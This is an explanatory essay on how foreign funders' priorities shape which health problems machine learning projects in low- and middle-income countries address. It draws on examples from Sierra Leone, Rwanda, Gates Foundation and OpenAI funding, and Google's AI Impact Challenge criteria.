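# Who chooses the problems for machine learning in global health: funders' priorities, local needs and what gets built

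## What choosing a problem means in health AI, and why funding enters into it

Machine learning is a kind of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a rule from examples, such as X-rays labelled by doctors, and applies it to new cases. Health services use it to read scans, identify patients at risk and forecast how much medicine a clinic will need. Most success stories come from rich countries, which have the data. Mathur, Purkayastha and Gichoya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, called the health needs of people in resource-limited settings "vastly overlooked" in the field.

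When teams build for poorer countries, the money often comes from a foundation, an aid agency or a technology company based elsewhere. A funder, or donor, here means an organization that pays for a project from outside the health system the project serves. The question is whether funders' priorities decide which health problems these teams work on, how far those priorities differ from local needs, and whether the tools are worse as a result.

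The countries discussed here are usually called low- and middle-income countries, or LMICs. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains how the Bank sorts economies each July into four groups by gross national income per person. "LMIC" covers every group except the top one. In the classification that ran to June 2026, the Bank set the upper limit for LMICs at $13,935 a year and the line for "low income" at $1,135. This wide range includes both Viet Nam, which has just moved into the upper-middle group thanks to its exports, and Togo, which left the low-income group mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population. Such variation is reason enough to treat a claim about what "LMICs" need with some suspicion.

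### Selecting a problem and formulating it

Problem selection means deciding which health problem a project will work on. Problem formulation comes later and turns the chosen problem into something a model can predict or optimise. For example, a team selects a problem when it decides to work on tuberculosis, and formulates it when it decides that the model will predict whether a radiologist would mark a chest X-ray as suspicious.

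A model's target variable is the quantity it learns to predict. Often nobody has measured what people care about, so the team picks a measurable stand-in, called a proxy.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) shows how far a problem can drift from its original goal. It draws on six months of fieldwork inside an American company's data science team. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. They settled on calling a lead good if the dealer could finance it. Few dealers shared their decisions, though, so the team turned to predicting credit scores, which nobody had set out to do, and then to predicting only whether a score was above 500. The data could not support even that, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas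 call the result a chain of proxies and conclude that the available data and methods shape the problem as much as the original goal does.

This case comes from car finance and is not evidence about health, but it suggests that problem selection and formulation are not fully separate. A team that cannot find a workable target variable for one problem may quietly move to another.

### From a funder's strategy to a product

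Picture an invented district with forty clinics and one pharmacist who supplies them. Every quarter some clinics run out of antimalarials, antibiotics or tuberculosis tablets, while others have boxes going out of date. The money reaches the district like this:

1. A foundation abroad sets its strategy. For five years, its spending on health AI will go to earlier diagnosis.
2. The foundation turns the strategy into a funding call, which is a published invitation to apply, with themes, eligibility rules and scoring criteria. The theme this year is image-based diagnosis.
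3. A university team in the capital writes a proposal. The pharmacist has told its members about the empty shelves, but the call has no heading under which to put them. The team proposes software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis.
4. The team fixes a target variable (whether a radiologist marked the image as suspicious) and a success metric (agreement with radiologists in nine cases out of ten).
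5. Two years later the district has a product, and it meets the metric. The software flags a woman who does have tuberculosis, and her clinic has no tablets to give her.

Nobody in this story behaved badly. Tuberculosis is a real problem, the team needed a grant, and the foundation got what it paid for. It seems more troubling that nobody weighed the pharmacist's problem against tuberculosis diagnosis before it was dropped. It dropped out between the second and third steps because there was nowhere to write it down.

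The foundation has a good case, too. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023) write in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* that machine learning has shown the most promise in medical imaging, though they add that African hospitals have few imaging devices because of the cost. A funder that sticks to one kind of tool can learn to tell good proposals from bad ones and can compare results across countries. It might also say that stocking clinics is the government's job and that software can't do it. Some critics of health AI would agree about the limits of software. In a profile by the Harvard Global Health Institute, Satchit Balsari, who teaches emergency medicine at Harvard, lists unreliable inventories among the problems that a chatbot will not solve.

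Some shortages, however, are prediction problems. Sierra Leone gives free care to pregnant women and young children, and its clinics receive the medicines for it once a quarter. Officials at the national supply agency told Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled, even when the country had enough stock in total, because the medicines were in the wrong places. The team, which included agency staff, built a model that forecasts demand for each product at each facility, and an optimiser that divides the central stock to keep expected shortages low. In 2023 the government tried the system in five of the sixteen districts, chosen by a randomised schedule. Consumption of the allocated products there was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the system,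 based on the comparison districts, and the server fee was $30 a month. Clinics record the medicines they hand out but not the patients they turn away, so the team used consumption as a proxy for whether patients were getting the medicines they needed, assuming that clinics do not give medicine to people who have no use for it.

Foreign funding in Sierra Leone has not always gone to the wrong priorities. From 2018 the United States Agency for International Development paid for Project Last Mile, which built software to digitise the country's supply data so that clinics could restock more often. The project addressed exactly the problem that the pharmacist would have named, but by 2023, according to Chung and colleagues, logistical difficulties had limited its systems to about 8% of facilities.

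### Where the worry came from

The suspicion that research money bypasses the sickest people is much older than health AI. In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international body, published figures on where the money went. According to the summary in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996), the world spent roughly $30 billion on health research, and 5% of it went to the health problems of developing countries, where 93% of the years of potential life lost occurred. Later writers rounded these figures to "less than 10%" and "more than 90%", and the disparity became known as the "10/90 gap".

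Years of potential life lost count only deaths. Researchers now usually measure disease burden, the health that a population loses to a disease, in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, and WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* (2024), from the World Health Organization, gives the total as a sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years of healthy life lost to disability

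Analysts calculate the first part by adding up the years that each person who died could still have expected to live. For the second, they multiply the number of people who are ill by the length of the illness and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equal to being dead). The weights come from surveys of tens of thousands of ordinary people in several countries, as *The burden of brain disorders in Norway* describes. *Trends and disparities in tuberculosis burden in Kazakhstan and Mongolia (2017–2021)* uses a weight of 0.333 for tuberculosis without HIV.

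Suppose two people in the invented district die of tuberculosis in a year, one with 40 years of expected life ahead and the other with 30. Together they lose 70 years of life. Another 30 people are ill with it all year, which adds about 10 years lost to disability (30 × 0.333). The district's tuberculosis burden is therefore about 80 DALYs.

Those 80 DALYs are a reason to do something about tuberculosis, but they don't show whether the district lacks diagnosis or drugs. If a patient dies because the tablets ran out, the death is still recorded under tuberculosis, because the tables classify deaths by disease. More generally, Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, argues that the need for research depends not only on the burden, but also on whether new knowledge or products are missing and on what other researchers are already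 doing.

The 10/90 gap needs careful handling. Its figures are old, and *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* concedes that their accuracy is disputed, though it holds that the imbalance is real. The gap also concerns a slightly different problem from the one usually raised about health AI. It compares all health research money with all ill health, and by Viergever's account about 60% of that money comes from for-profit companies, which prefer profitable research. The complaint is that money never reaches the problems of poor countries, whereas with health AI the complaint is usually about who directs the money that does. The Commission also found that, within research on developing countries, management research was among the neglected fields, while biomedical and clinical work was doing somewhat better. This less famous finding may be more relevant here, since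 getting medicines to the right clinic is a management problem.

Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into machine learning in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*. They divide a project into five stages, each of which raises ethical questions. The first is problem selection, followed by data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development, and what happens after deployment. They argue that choosing a research question becomes a matter of justice when the questions researchers propose and funders pay for centre on the needs of people who are already well off. Their global example is the 10/90 gap. Their American example is sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients and gets far less federal research money per patient than cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease of similar severity that is more common in white patients. They add that it matters who the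 researchers are, because scientists from different groups tend to pick different topics.

Problem selection comes before the other stages, so a team can collect balanced data, choose a sound target variable and check the model for bias in every group of patients without helping people whose disease was never chosen. The evidence Chen and colleagues give for this stage concerns health research in general. They apply it to machine learning by analogy, which is plausible, but they do not trace any machine learning project back to a funder's decision.

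### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about funders and health AI tend to contain three claims:

- Problem selection follows funders.
- Funders' priorities differ from local needs.
- Worse tools result.

People easily run these claims together. Asiedu and colleagues write that scarce government money for research in African countries leads to problem definitions "more in line with external funding requirements, than with local needs", which combines a claim about who steers the choice of problems with a claim about a mismatch. They assert this without measuring it. Balsari, in the Harvard Global Health Institute profile, says that AI developers are working on "problems that neither clinicians nor patients prioritized" and that better health is therefore unlikely to follow, which combines the mismatch with its result. Both may well be right, but each claim can be true while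 the others are false. Project Last Mile had a foreign funder and still matched a local need, and an X-ray reader that nobody in the district asked for could still save lives in a clinic that had tablets.

Projects would match the calls that paid for them even if funders did not influence what teams chose to work on, because teams that like imaging apply to imaging calls. Better evidence that selection follows funders would be the same teams changing subject when a funder changes its theme, or records of what they wanted to propose and dropped. It would also have to address the many rival explanations Viergever lists, such as researchers' own preferences, the prospect of publication, patient advocacy and media attention. *ICTD for Healthcare in Ghana* (2009) compares two health technology projects and reports that their different origins had far-reaching effects on how each framed its problem.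 In one, a social entrepreneurship programme and an American medical school provided the money, and the investigator wanted something that could pay for itself and spread to other countries. That fits the claim that selection follows funders, but the paper compares only two projects, and the influence of the money is hard to separate from the training and ambitions of the people who ran them.

Identifying a mismatch between funders' priorities and local needs requires a measure of need that does not come from the funder. Disease burden figures are one such measure, though they miss supply shortages. Another is to ask local people, ideally before the call for proposals comes out, because a team hoping for a grant has an incentive to find that the district's greatest need is the one named in the call.

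The claim about worse tools is the hardest to test. Testing it would mean comparing tools for problems that outsiders chose with tools for problems that local people chose, built by similarly skilled teams on similar budgets, and judging them by what happened to patients. Accuracy is not enough, since the X-ray reader in the invented district was accurate. The Sierra Leone evaluation is a fair model of how to measure a result because it has a comparison group and an outcome close to what patients need. It cannot show whether a tool for a different problem, chosen by a funder, would have done less good. Many projects do not measure results even this well. Balsari complains that the usual measures of success are adoption and enrolment.

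### Whose need counts as local

"Local need" means a health problem that people in the place would put first, but they disagree, with good reason, about which one that is. In the invented district, the health ministry might want fewer deaths in childbirth because it is accountable for the national figure. A hospital doctor who reads forty X-rays a night might be delighted with the foundation's software. Community health workers, who visit families at home, might put malaria tests first, and patients might be tired of walking two hours to a clinic that has no supplies.

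Before the new system, staff in Sierra Leone divided medicines among districts largely with a spreadsheet tool. Chung and colleagues report that district pharmacists often changed its figures by hand because they thought the estimates did not reflect their facilities' needs. The dispute was over quantities, among people who already agreed that the problem was medicines. Disputes over which problem to work on are likely to be sharper.

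Staff at the car-finance company had many opinions about what made a lead good, but everyone on the business side could agree that a good lead brought business to the dealer, who was the paying customer. Disputes over health projects could end the same way, with agreement on what the funder wants. A funder can probably find someone local who shares its chosen theme, and the doctor with the forty X-rays would sign the letter of support in good faith. So a statement that a project does or does not meet local needs is incomplete unless it identifies who ranked those needs.

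## Who pays for health AI in low-income countries and what they fund

Information about who funds health AI in low-income countries is scattered across press releases, grant databases and newspaper stories, so anyone who wants a list of funders for one country usually has to compile it. Rwanda is a good example because it is small and several large funders work there.

### A list of payers for Rwanda

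*What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), an allAfrica article from the Kigali newspaper *The New Times*, covers six projects backed by the Gates Foundation, which Gates chairs. Only two are AI projects. The others include a syringe factory and pest-resistant crops.

The next records to check are the funders' own. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page links to a database of the foundation's committed grants. Other funders to check are international funds, companies and the government itself. The Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is easy to miss in a search for "AI", but its *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* (2026) reports that it has spent $1.9 billion in Rwanda since 2003, some of it on digital health.

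A first draft of the list might look like this:

| Payer | What for | Stated sum | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | Horizon1000: AI tools for primary care clinics | $50 million, to 2028 | Several countries; part of it is technology rather than money |
| Gates Foundation | Rwanda AI Scaling Hub | Up to $7.5 million over three years | An upper limit; not only for health |
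| Global Fund | HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and health systems | $1.9 billion since 2003 | AI share unknown |
| Unclear; the government runs it | National Health Intelligence Centre | Unknown | Running a centre and paying for it are different things |

The last column matters most because without it, a reader might add up the sums and conclude, very wrongly, that Rwanda has nearly $2 billion for health AI.

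### Horizon1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000 in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the two are jointly committing $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" and hope to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That averages $50,000 a clinic, but OpenAI does not separate cash from technology, or its own share from the foundation's, so the money that reaches a typical clinic could be far less. A later Associated Press story, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026), reported that OpenAI had committed $50 million "alongside the foundation", which sounds like a separate sum, but the parties' own announcement is the safer source.

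Rwanda already had its own plans for health AI, which its minister for information technology, Paula Ingabire, described at Davos (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). The country has more than 60,000 community health workers, and about 70% of the cases they deal with are malaria. The government wanted a tool to help them diagnose malaria and predict where cases would appear next. It also wanted AI to take over some administrative work, and better forecasts of demand for medicines so that clinics would not run out. The National Health Intelligence Centre, which uses real-time health data and AI, opened in April 2025 (allAfrica, 2026, *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre*). Horizon1000 was announced nine months later.

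Outsiders seem to have chosen Rwanda, although they did not bring the idea of health AI there. In Medical Device Network's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa*, Ingabire is "very grateful that the Gates Foundation has chosen Rwanda" as a starting point, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, attributes the choice to Rwanda's need and its government's enthusiasm for technology. Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. A country with the same shortage but a more sceptical ministry would presumably have been a less attractive starting point.

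The funders' list of problems partly overlaps with Rwanda's. OpenAI's announcement covers helping health workers navigate complex guidelines and reducing their paperwork. At Davos, Gates added appointments and a free "health advisor" for people in Africa. Malaria forecasts and medicine stocks, which Ingabire raised, do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, although *The New Times* lists "optimising resource allocation" among the programme's aims. OpenAI is best known for language models, which are well suited to guidelines and paperwork. When a funder contributes its own product, the problems that suit the product become cheaper to work on. This probably affects what gets done first, though that is an inference and Rwanda may still get its malaria forecasts.

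Even the tasks best suited to language models depend on local conditions. About three quarters of Rwanda's population speak Kinyarwanda, and Audace Niyonkuru, head of the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, warned in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) that tools that do not work in the language would be "a serious barrier to effective care".

There is little information about the programme's results. When Gates visited in July 2026, *The New Times* described the programme's plans and targets. In September the Associated Press still called it a pilot, and Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said it would soon include other African countries. Neither report gives the number of clinics reached or patients helped.

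### The Gates Foundation's billion

Horizon1000 is small beside what the foundation announced on 15 September 2026, together with its annual Goalkeepers report on progress towards the United Nations' development goals. It plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) sets out the approximate split:

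- 40% for health
- 40% for education, including classrooms in the United States
- 10% for agriculture
- 10% for "digital foundations", such as datasets in languages that AI tools handle badly

The health share is therefore about $400 million. It will fund diagnostics, decision-making tools for frontline health workers, tools for maternal and newborn care, and drug and vaccine discovery. One example from the Associated Press is software that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they overlooked.

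The $400 million for health covers drug discovery as well as software for clinics in low-income countries. Drug discovery is expensive, and much of it could happen in laboratories far from the patients. The foundation's announcement doesn't break down the health share, so clinic tools could receive most of it or a modest fraction.

Medicine stocks are not on the announcement's list either, but the list is only illustrative, and people at the foundation clearly know about the problem. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Gates describes meeting a Rwandan community health worker, Gaudence Ngendahayo, and imagines her phone predicting which medicines her patients will need before stocks run out. A team with a supply-forecasting idea has some reason to hope for funding, but it would still have to find a call for proposals that fits.

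The commitment is modest by the foundation's standards. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*, puts the foundation's annual budget at a record $9 billion. Spread evenly, the health AI money would come to $200 million a year, or a little over 2% of that budget. Suzman called the AI totals a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on commercial products. But $200 million a year is an enormous amount for a small team in Kigali or Freetown, and the preferences of whoever hands it out will matter a great deal.

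### Who paid before, and what the aid cuts changed

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was another large funder until the Trump administration shut it down in 2025. It paid for the work on medicine supply data in Sierra Leone under Project Last Mile. It also tried to influence the field through a 2019 report, published with the Rockefeller Foundation, on how AI might help health services in poorer countries and where donors should invest.

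The Gates Foundation made its first large call for AI projects in 2023, under its Grand Challenges programme. According to Devex's *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*, the budget was initially $3 million, for grants of $100,000 each, and proposals came from nearly 50 countries. The foundation later raised the total to $5 million. Zameer Brey, who leads its work on spreading new technology, said in Exemplars News' *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer* that 1,334 applications arrived in 14 days, and he thought at least 100 of them were really high quality. The foundation made nearly 50 grants, about one for every 27 applications.

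Brey took the response as proof that researchers in poorer countries were ready for AI, which seems right. It also means that at least 50 good ideas needed another funder, and Brey said that other funders were considering some of them. The 1,334 applications might be useful evidence about problem selection, since they show what teams wanted to do before a funder had sorted them. The evidence is imperfect because the applicants had read the call, and the call covered development as well as health.

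Foreign aid then fell by more than 25%, according to IT-Online's summary of the *2026 Gates Foundation Annual Letter*. In the letter, Suzman (2026) wrote that wealthy countries had withdrawn tens of billions of dollars in health and development funding, while debt left low-income countries with less to spend themselves. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that 2025 was almost certainly the first year this century in which preventable child mortality rose, and that aid cuts were the primary reason, particularly the "very abrupt closure of USAID". Britain and other European donors had also cut back.

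Cuts like these give the remaining funders more influence even if their own spending stays the same. Suppose a foundation provides $10 of every $100 spent in a field, and everyone else then cuts their spending by a quarter. The total falls to $77.50, and the foundation's share rises from 10% to about 13%. The Gates Foundation has also been raising its budget during this period. Edgecliffe-Johnson reports that Suzman thinks its influence has never been greater, "but for the wrong reason". These figures are for aid and global health in general. Estimating the foundation's share of health AI spending would require a full list of payers, and the estimate would need the same caveats.

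Suzman told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments cut, though he expects the $1 billion to grow. He also told the Associated Press that he would keep pressing the American government on aid: "We haven't given up on the U.S."

### The other payers in 2026

Health AI in low-income countries still has several funders besides the Gates Foundation. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, said at Davos that it has put $170 million into AI-based tuberculosis screening over four years. The screening is used in camps for Sudanese refugees in Chad, where mobile clinics take chest X-rays but there are no radiologists to read them. This is the sort of tool the invented foundation paid for, and the case for it is very strong in these camps. Sands was also the panel's bluntest critic of choosing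 tools before problems. He compared people who promote such tools to people "running around with a whole lot of hammers looking for nails", and said many African clinics lack an internet connection or even power.

Governments still fund some of this work. Japan is paying for an AI health programme in Ghana that concentrates on climate-sensitive diseases (Whitehead, 2026, *WHO, UNDP and Japan Launch AI Health Programme in Ghana*). The United States has not withdrawn entirely. In 2025 the State Department announced a $150 million partnership with the American drone company Zipline to carry medical supplies in several countries. The US administration favours technology in aid so long as American companies benefit, according to *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (Rinaldi, 2026), an Italian article sceptical of the Gates plan.

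Companies often give services instead of money. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, promised $100 million in AI and cloud resources over five years, according to Njaaga, in *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI*. Health charities, government agencies and research institutions will receive these as credits and tools, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AWS Commits $100m in Cloud and AI Credits to Health Projects*. Many teams struggle to get computing power. Brey described researchers "pleading for access to compute" who could not even rent it online because of problems with credit cards and foreign exchange. But a district that needs another pharmacist or a van cannot buy either with computing credits.

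Some organisations involved in health AI may not be funders. *Abu Dhabi's M42 Enters Africa With 10-Year Botswana Health Deal* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that M42, a health technology group from Abu Dhabi, has a ten-year partnership with Botswana's health ministry that covers AI, genomics and supply chains. Such a partnership could be a gift, an investment or a contract for which Botswana pays, and who has the power to set its priorities depends on which it is.

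The number of funders also overstates the number of independent decisions. The Gates Foundation is in the OpenAI programme and has a separate $200 million partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It and two other large health funders, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, are putting $60 million into evaluating health AI tools, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). In Nigeria it is working on AI for maternal health with the foundation of MTN, an African telecoms company, according to Whitehead's September 2026 report. Each partner presumably has some say, but a project that failed to interest the Gates Foundation would have fewer independent funders to approach than the list suggests.

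### The case for philanthropy, and the reply to it

Gates argues for this spending on the grounds that markets neglect poor people's needs. He writes in the announcement that "the people with the greatest needs often have the least power" over where innovation and investment go. Companies develop tools for customers who can pay. A diagnostic tool may benefit a clinic in rural Rwanda more than a private hospital in Boston, but the clinic brings the developer no revenue, so the hospital's version comes first and the clinic's may never come. Philanthropy can pay on the clinic's behalf. In July 2026, Gates said that if things take their normal course, AI will benefit "a very narrow part of the world", which he called a great injustice (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

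In *A big announcement on AI in Africa*, Gates writes that the Gates Foundation aims to close the innovation gap between rich countries and everyone else, as it has tried to do for 25 years with medicines and vaccines, so that people in poor countries do not have to wait decades. Suzman says in the interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson that companies have to earn a return for their shareholders, so a foundation can help create a market for them by investing directly or by guaranteeing that somebody will buy a certain volume.

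In *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, Mateen (2026), chief AI officer at the global health organisation PATH, writes that start-ups across Africa raised about $4 billion of venture capital in 2025. One AI company in San Francisco raised ten times as much that year. Africa has about a quarter of the world's disease burden and 3% of its health workers. Mateen sees nothing wrong with philanthropy filling some of the funding gap, but warns that grants end and that governments are rarely ready to take over.

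The tools are skewed too. According to the foundation, more than 90% of the training data for early large language models came from English-language sources. When Brey gave a model a typical case of a patient with both tuberculosis and HIV, it got the diagnosis and the treatment wrong. It did far better once he added his location. One person's test of one prompt is weak evidence, but a developer whose customers were in southern Africa would probably have caught the problem early.

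"Market failure" covers two separate problems here. Economists use the term for cases in which a market wastes opportunities to make people better off. For example, anyone can copy a Kinyarwanda speech dataset once it exists, so few companies want to pay to create it. Outside money fixes this problem. The second problem is unequal incomes, which leave poor patients unable to outbid rich ones. Correcting that requires someone else to decide what those patients would have bought.

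Critics reply that the market argument is a reason for someone to pay, but doesn't settle who should choose the problem. If a company in San Francisco would have ignored the district's pharmacist, and a foundation in Seattle funds image-based diagnosis instead, an outsider still makes the choice. The foundation means well and does not need a profit, which is a real improvement, but the pharmacist has no more say than before. Asiedu and colleagues make a version of this reply when they complain that problem definitions follow external funding requirements. Gates admits to a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, though he says that profit does not motivate his views.

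An opinion piece published by allAfrica is more favourable to Horizon1000. The writer, a bioethics fellow at Harvard and co-founder of a Rwandan-owned medicines company, thinks it fits Rwanda's own priorities and calls it the next step in a "locally led journey". But the writer also says that "justice needs to be defined by Rwandans" and proposes several tests, including whether the first clinics to get AI are in the districts with the worst staff shortages and disease burdens, or merely in those with the best internet connections. This test is useful because anyone with a list of the clinics could check it.

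The Gates Foundation says it already listens. In its *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman writes of starting from local realities "rather than assuming solutions from the outside" and of supporting governments "as they define their own priorities". Ingabire's list is some evidence that this can happen. The foundation could also fairly argue that, with aid falling and debts rising, turning down an outsider's money might mean that the tool never gets built, rather than that local people choose a better one. Even so, a government with several funders can turn down a poor offer, though aid cuts have made this harder. Rwanda, which was also talking to Anthropic in January, is in a better position than most.

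I think money reserved for AI raises the harder question. Paulin Basinga, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, told a meeting in Nairobi in November 2026 that "It is not every time you need to deploy AI." He added that people can sometimes solve the problem themselves, and warned that technology cannot substitute for investment in basic services (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Africa Chief Dr. Basinga Urges Africa to Prioritise Practical Ai*, 2026). Rinaldi notes that Zipline's drones can bring blood to remote parts of Rwanda in minutes, but they need clinics to fly to, and the aid cuts threaten to close some of them.

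A district that takes Basinga's advice and concludes that it needs a second pharmacist cannot use the $1 billion to pay for one. It would have to seek money from its own government or from another part of the foundation's budget, most of which is not for AI. Suzman says the foundation sees AI as an addition to conventional health funding. He also told Edgecliffe-Johnson that every grant is a trade-off against something the foundation leaves unfunded. When the foundation sets aside a budget for AI, it makes part of that trade-off before anyone has asked the district what it needs.

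## Reading a funding call for the choices it has already made

In the invented district, the pharmacist's empty shelves were left out because the foundation's call had no heading for them. A funder can also rule out a problem less visibly, through the rules on who may apply, the review criteria, the length of the grant and the kind of help that comes with it. Most calls are public, so anyone can check them for these restrictions.

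### What 35 funding documents show

*Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 documents from 23 funders, covering 2017 to 2025 and about $410 million in funding. The paper is about "AI for social good", a label funders and researchers use for AI projects aimed at social problems, including health.

The researchers searched Google much as an applicant would, combining terms for the cause ("public health", "equity"), the method ("AI", "data science") and the money ("grant", "award"). They found 296 links, then followed references on those pages to further programmes. They kept a document if the funder itself had published it, if the programme applied AI or similar technology to a social problem, and if it gave details such as the amount, duration and eligibility rules. That left 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements. They excluded programmes that offered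 only training or computing resources, which would have ruled out Amazon's $100 million in cloud credits.

All the funders have their headquarters in rich countries. Of the 35 documents, 26 have a funder based in the United States, five in the United Kingdom and four in Canada. The programmes reach much further, with 14 open worldwide and nine for Africa, compared with five for the United States. The search explains some of the imbalance in where funders are based, because English queries mostly find English-speaking funders. A call published in French by a ministry in Dakar, for example, could not have appeared. But a team in Africa searching online in English for this kind of money will also mostly find calls from funders on other continents.

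Lin and colleagues read each document for its background, expected outcomes, eligibility rules and support. They place the language on a spectrum from "techno-centric", which puts the technology first, to "balanced", which also gives weight to understanding the local problem. These placements are interpretive, and they do not count how many documents fall at each end. They also warn that the sample is neither complete nor representative.

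Only part of the study's evidence is about health. Going by the subjects listed, nine of the 19 calls are about health, and two of those nine are open only to applicants in the United States. None of the announcements is mainly about health, and the $410 million includes money for American local newspapers and for finding lead water pipes. The study also examines only what funders wrote, so it can show which choices they made in advance but not whether worse projects followed.

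### Background: has the funder fixed the problem, the tool or both?

A call usually opens with the problem that the funder wants to solve, but Lin and colleagues found that in several of the documents the funder had already chosen the solution too. In 2019 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, invited proposals for data science, machine learning, AI "or similar technology solutions" that would benefit humanity. One of its examples was mapping schools and health centres automatically from satellite images, but it did not explain who needed the map. When Microsoft announced a programme for humanitarian work, it called AI a "game changer" for relief organisations without saying which of their problems AI could address.

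Some of the funders gave a reason for wanting AI and others did not. That is more informative than the fact that they wanted it, since the search was for AI funding. A call on climate change in Africa, funded by the Canadian and Swedish aid agencies IDRC and Sida, described the continent's droughts and wildfires and included a question for applicants about how they had involved the people meant to benefit. The Mozilla Foundation asked whether AI could help document pollution, without assuming that it could.

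Lin and colleagues prefer calls that focus on a specific problem, and they cite Wellcome's prize for data projects on anxiety and depression in young people as a good example. But local people may not have chosen the problem, however well a call describes it. Wellcome picked the conditions and the age group before anyone applied, whereas UNICEF's vague call let applicants propose almost any problem, provided they used AI. A call that is "balanced" in Lin and colleagues' sense can therefore leave less room for local problem selection than a techno-centric one.

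Some health funding calls specify both the problem and the tool. The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are paying for research through the *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP*, run by J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The first call funds evaluations of AI tools that help frontline health workers with clinical tasks such as triage, diagnosis or referral. J-PAL requires a clinical partner, such as a health ministry, so a ministry can have some say in which of these tools researchers test. A ministry that would rather have an evaluation of its medicine deliveries needs a different call, because the funders have already decided what the evidence will be about. The restriction is easy to defend, since clinics are starting to use such tools and somebody should find out whether they work.

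### Scoring criteria: the Google AI Impact Challenge

In autumn 2018 Google opened a $25 million competition for projects that used AI on social and environmental problems. The guide that Google gave applicants has five criteria, and Lin and colleagues discuss all but the last:

- **Impact:** how far the project addresses a societal challenge, whether research and data support it, and whether there is "a clear plan to deploy the AI model"
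- **Feasibility:** whether the plan is realistic and the team can get "a meaningful dataset", the expertise to apply AI and the right partners
- **Use of AI:** whether the proposal applies AI to the issue
- **Scalability:** whether the project can grow, serve as a model for others or advance the field
- **Responsibility:** whether the proposed use of AI fits Google's AI principles

Four of the five criteria presuppose AI, though only one has it in its name. A proposal without a model has nothing to deploy under Impact and no AI expertise to show under Feasibility, so it would do badly even if reviewers ignored the Use of AI criterion.

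Google let applicants choose any problem, whether in health, education, crisis response or another field, but they had to explain why they had chosen it. They could submit just an idea and needed no experience with AI. Google's list of acceptable AI algorithms included linear regression, a statistical method much older than computers. The application also asked how they would solve the problem without AI.

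The reviewers applied a stricter test than the one in the guide. According to Google's *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, published in 2019 after the competition, it had to be clear that AI introduced a solution "that otherwise would not be possible". Applicants who gave a good answer to the question about doing without AI might therefore have weakened their own application.

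Suppose the health office in the invented district had considered five ways to deal with its two main problems, missing medicines and undiagnosed tuberculosis. The table applies one interpretation of Google's criteria to each option and does not record how Google judged any applicant.

| Proposal | Would it qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a second pharmacist, or buy a van to move surplus medicines between clinics | No | No AI |
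| Reorder a medicine whenever a clinic has less than two months' supply | Probably not | Google's report counts rules-based systems as AI, but the pharmacist could apply this rule with a pencil |
| Forecast each clinic's demand from past records | Possibly | The office must show that a spreadsheet would not do, and that its records are good enough |
| Keep an existing stock system running for five years | No | It offers nothing new, and the grants last three years at most |
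| Read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis | Yes | AI has a clear role, and other countries could use the software |

The forecast is the hardest to judge. A proposal for Sierra Leone's system could have been strong, because the system outperformed the earlier, largely spreadsheet-based method. But a district that keeps its stock records on paper would struggle to produce a meaningful dataset, and the clinics that run out of stock most often may well have the worst records. The office might also have needed a partner to apply, since Google addressed the competition to nonprofits, social enterprises and research institutions.

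One of Google's 20 grants did support work on medical supplies. It went to Nexleaf Analytics, an American organisation, to predict whether vaccines would still be usable after passing through the refrigerated supply chain. So problems like the pharmacist's were eligible, but the cheapest ways of dealing with them were not.

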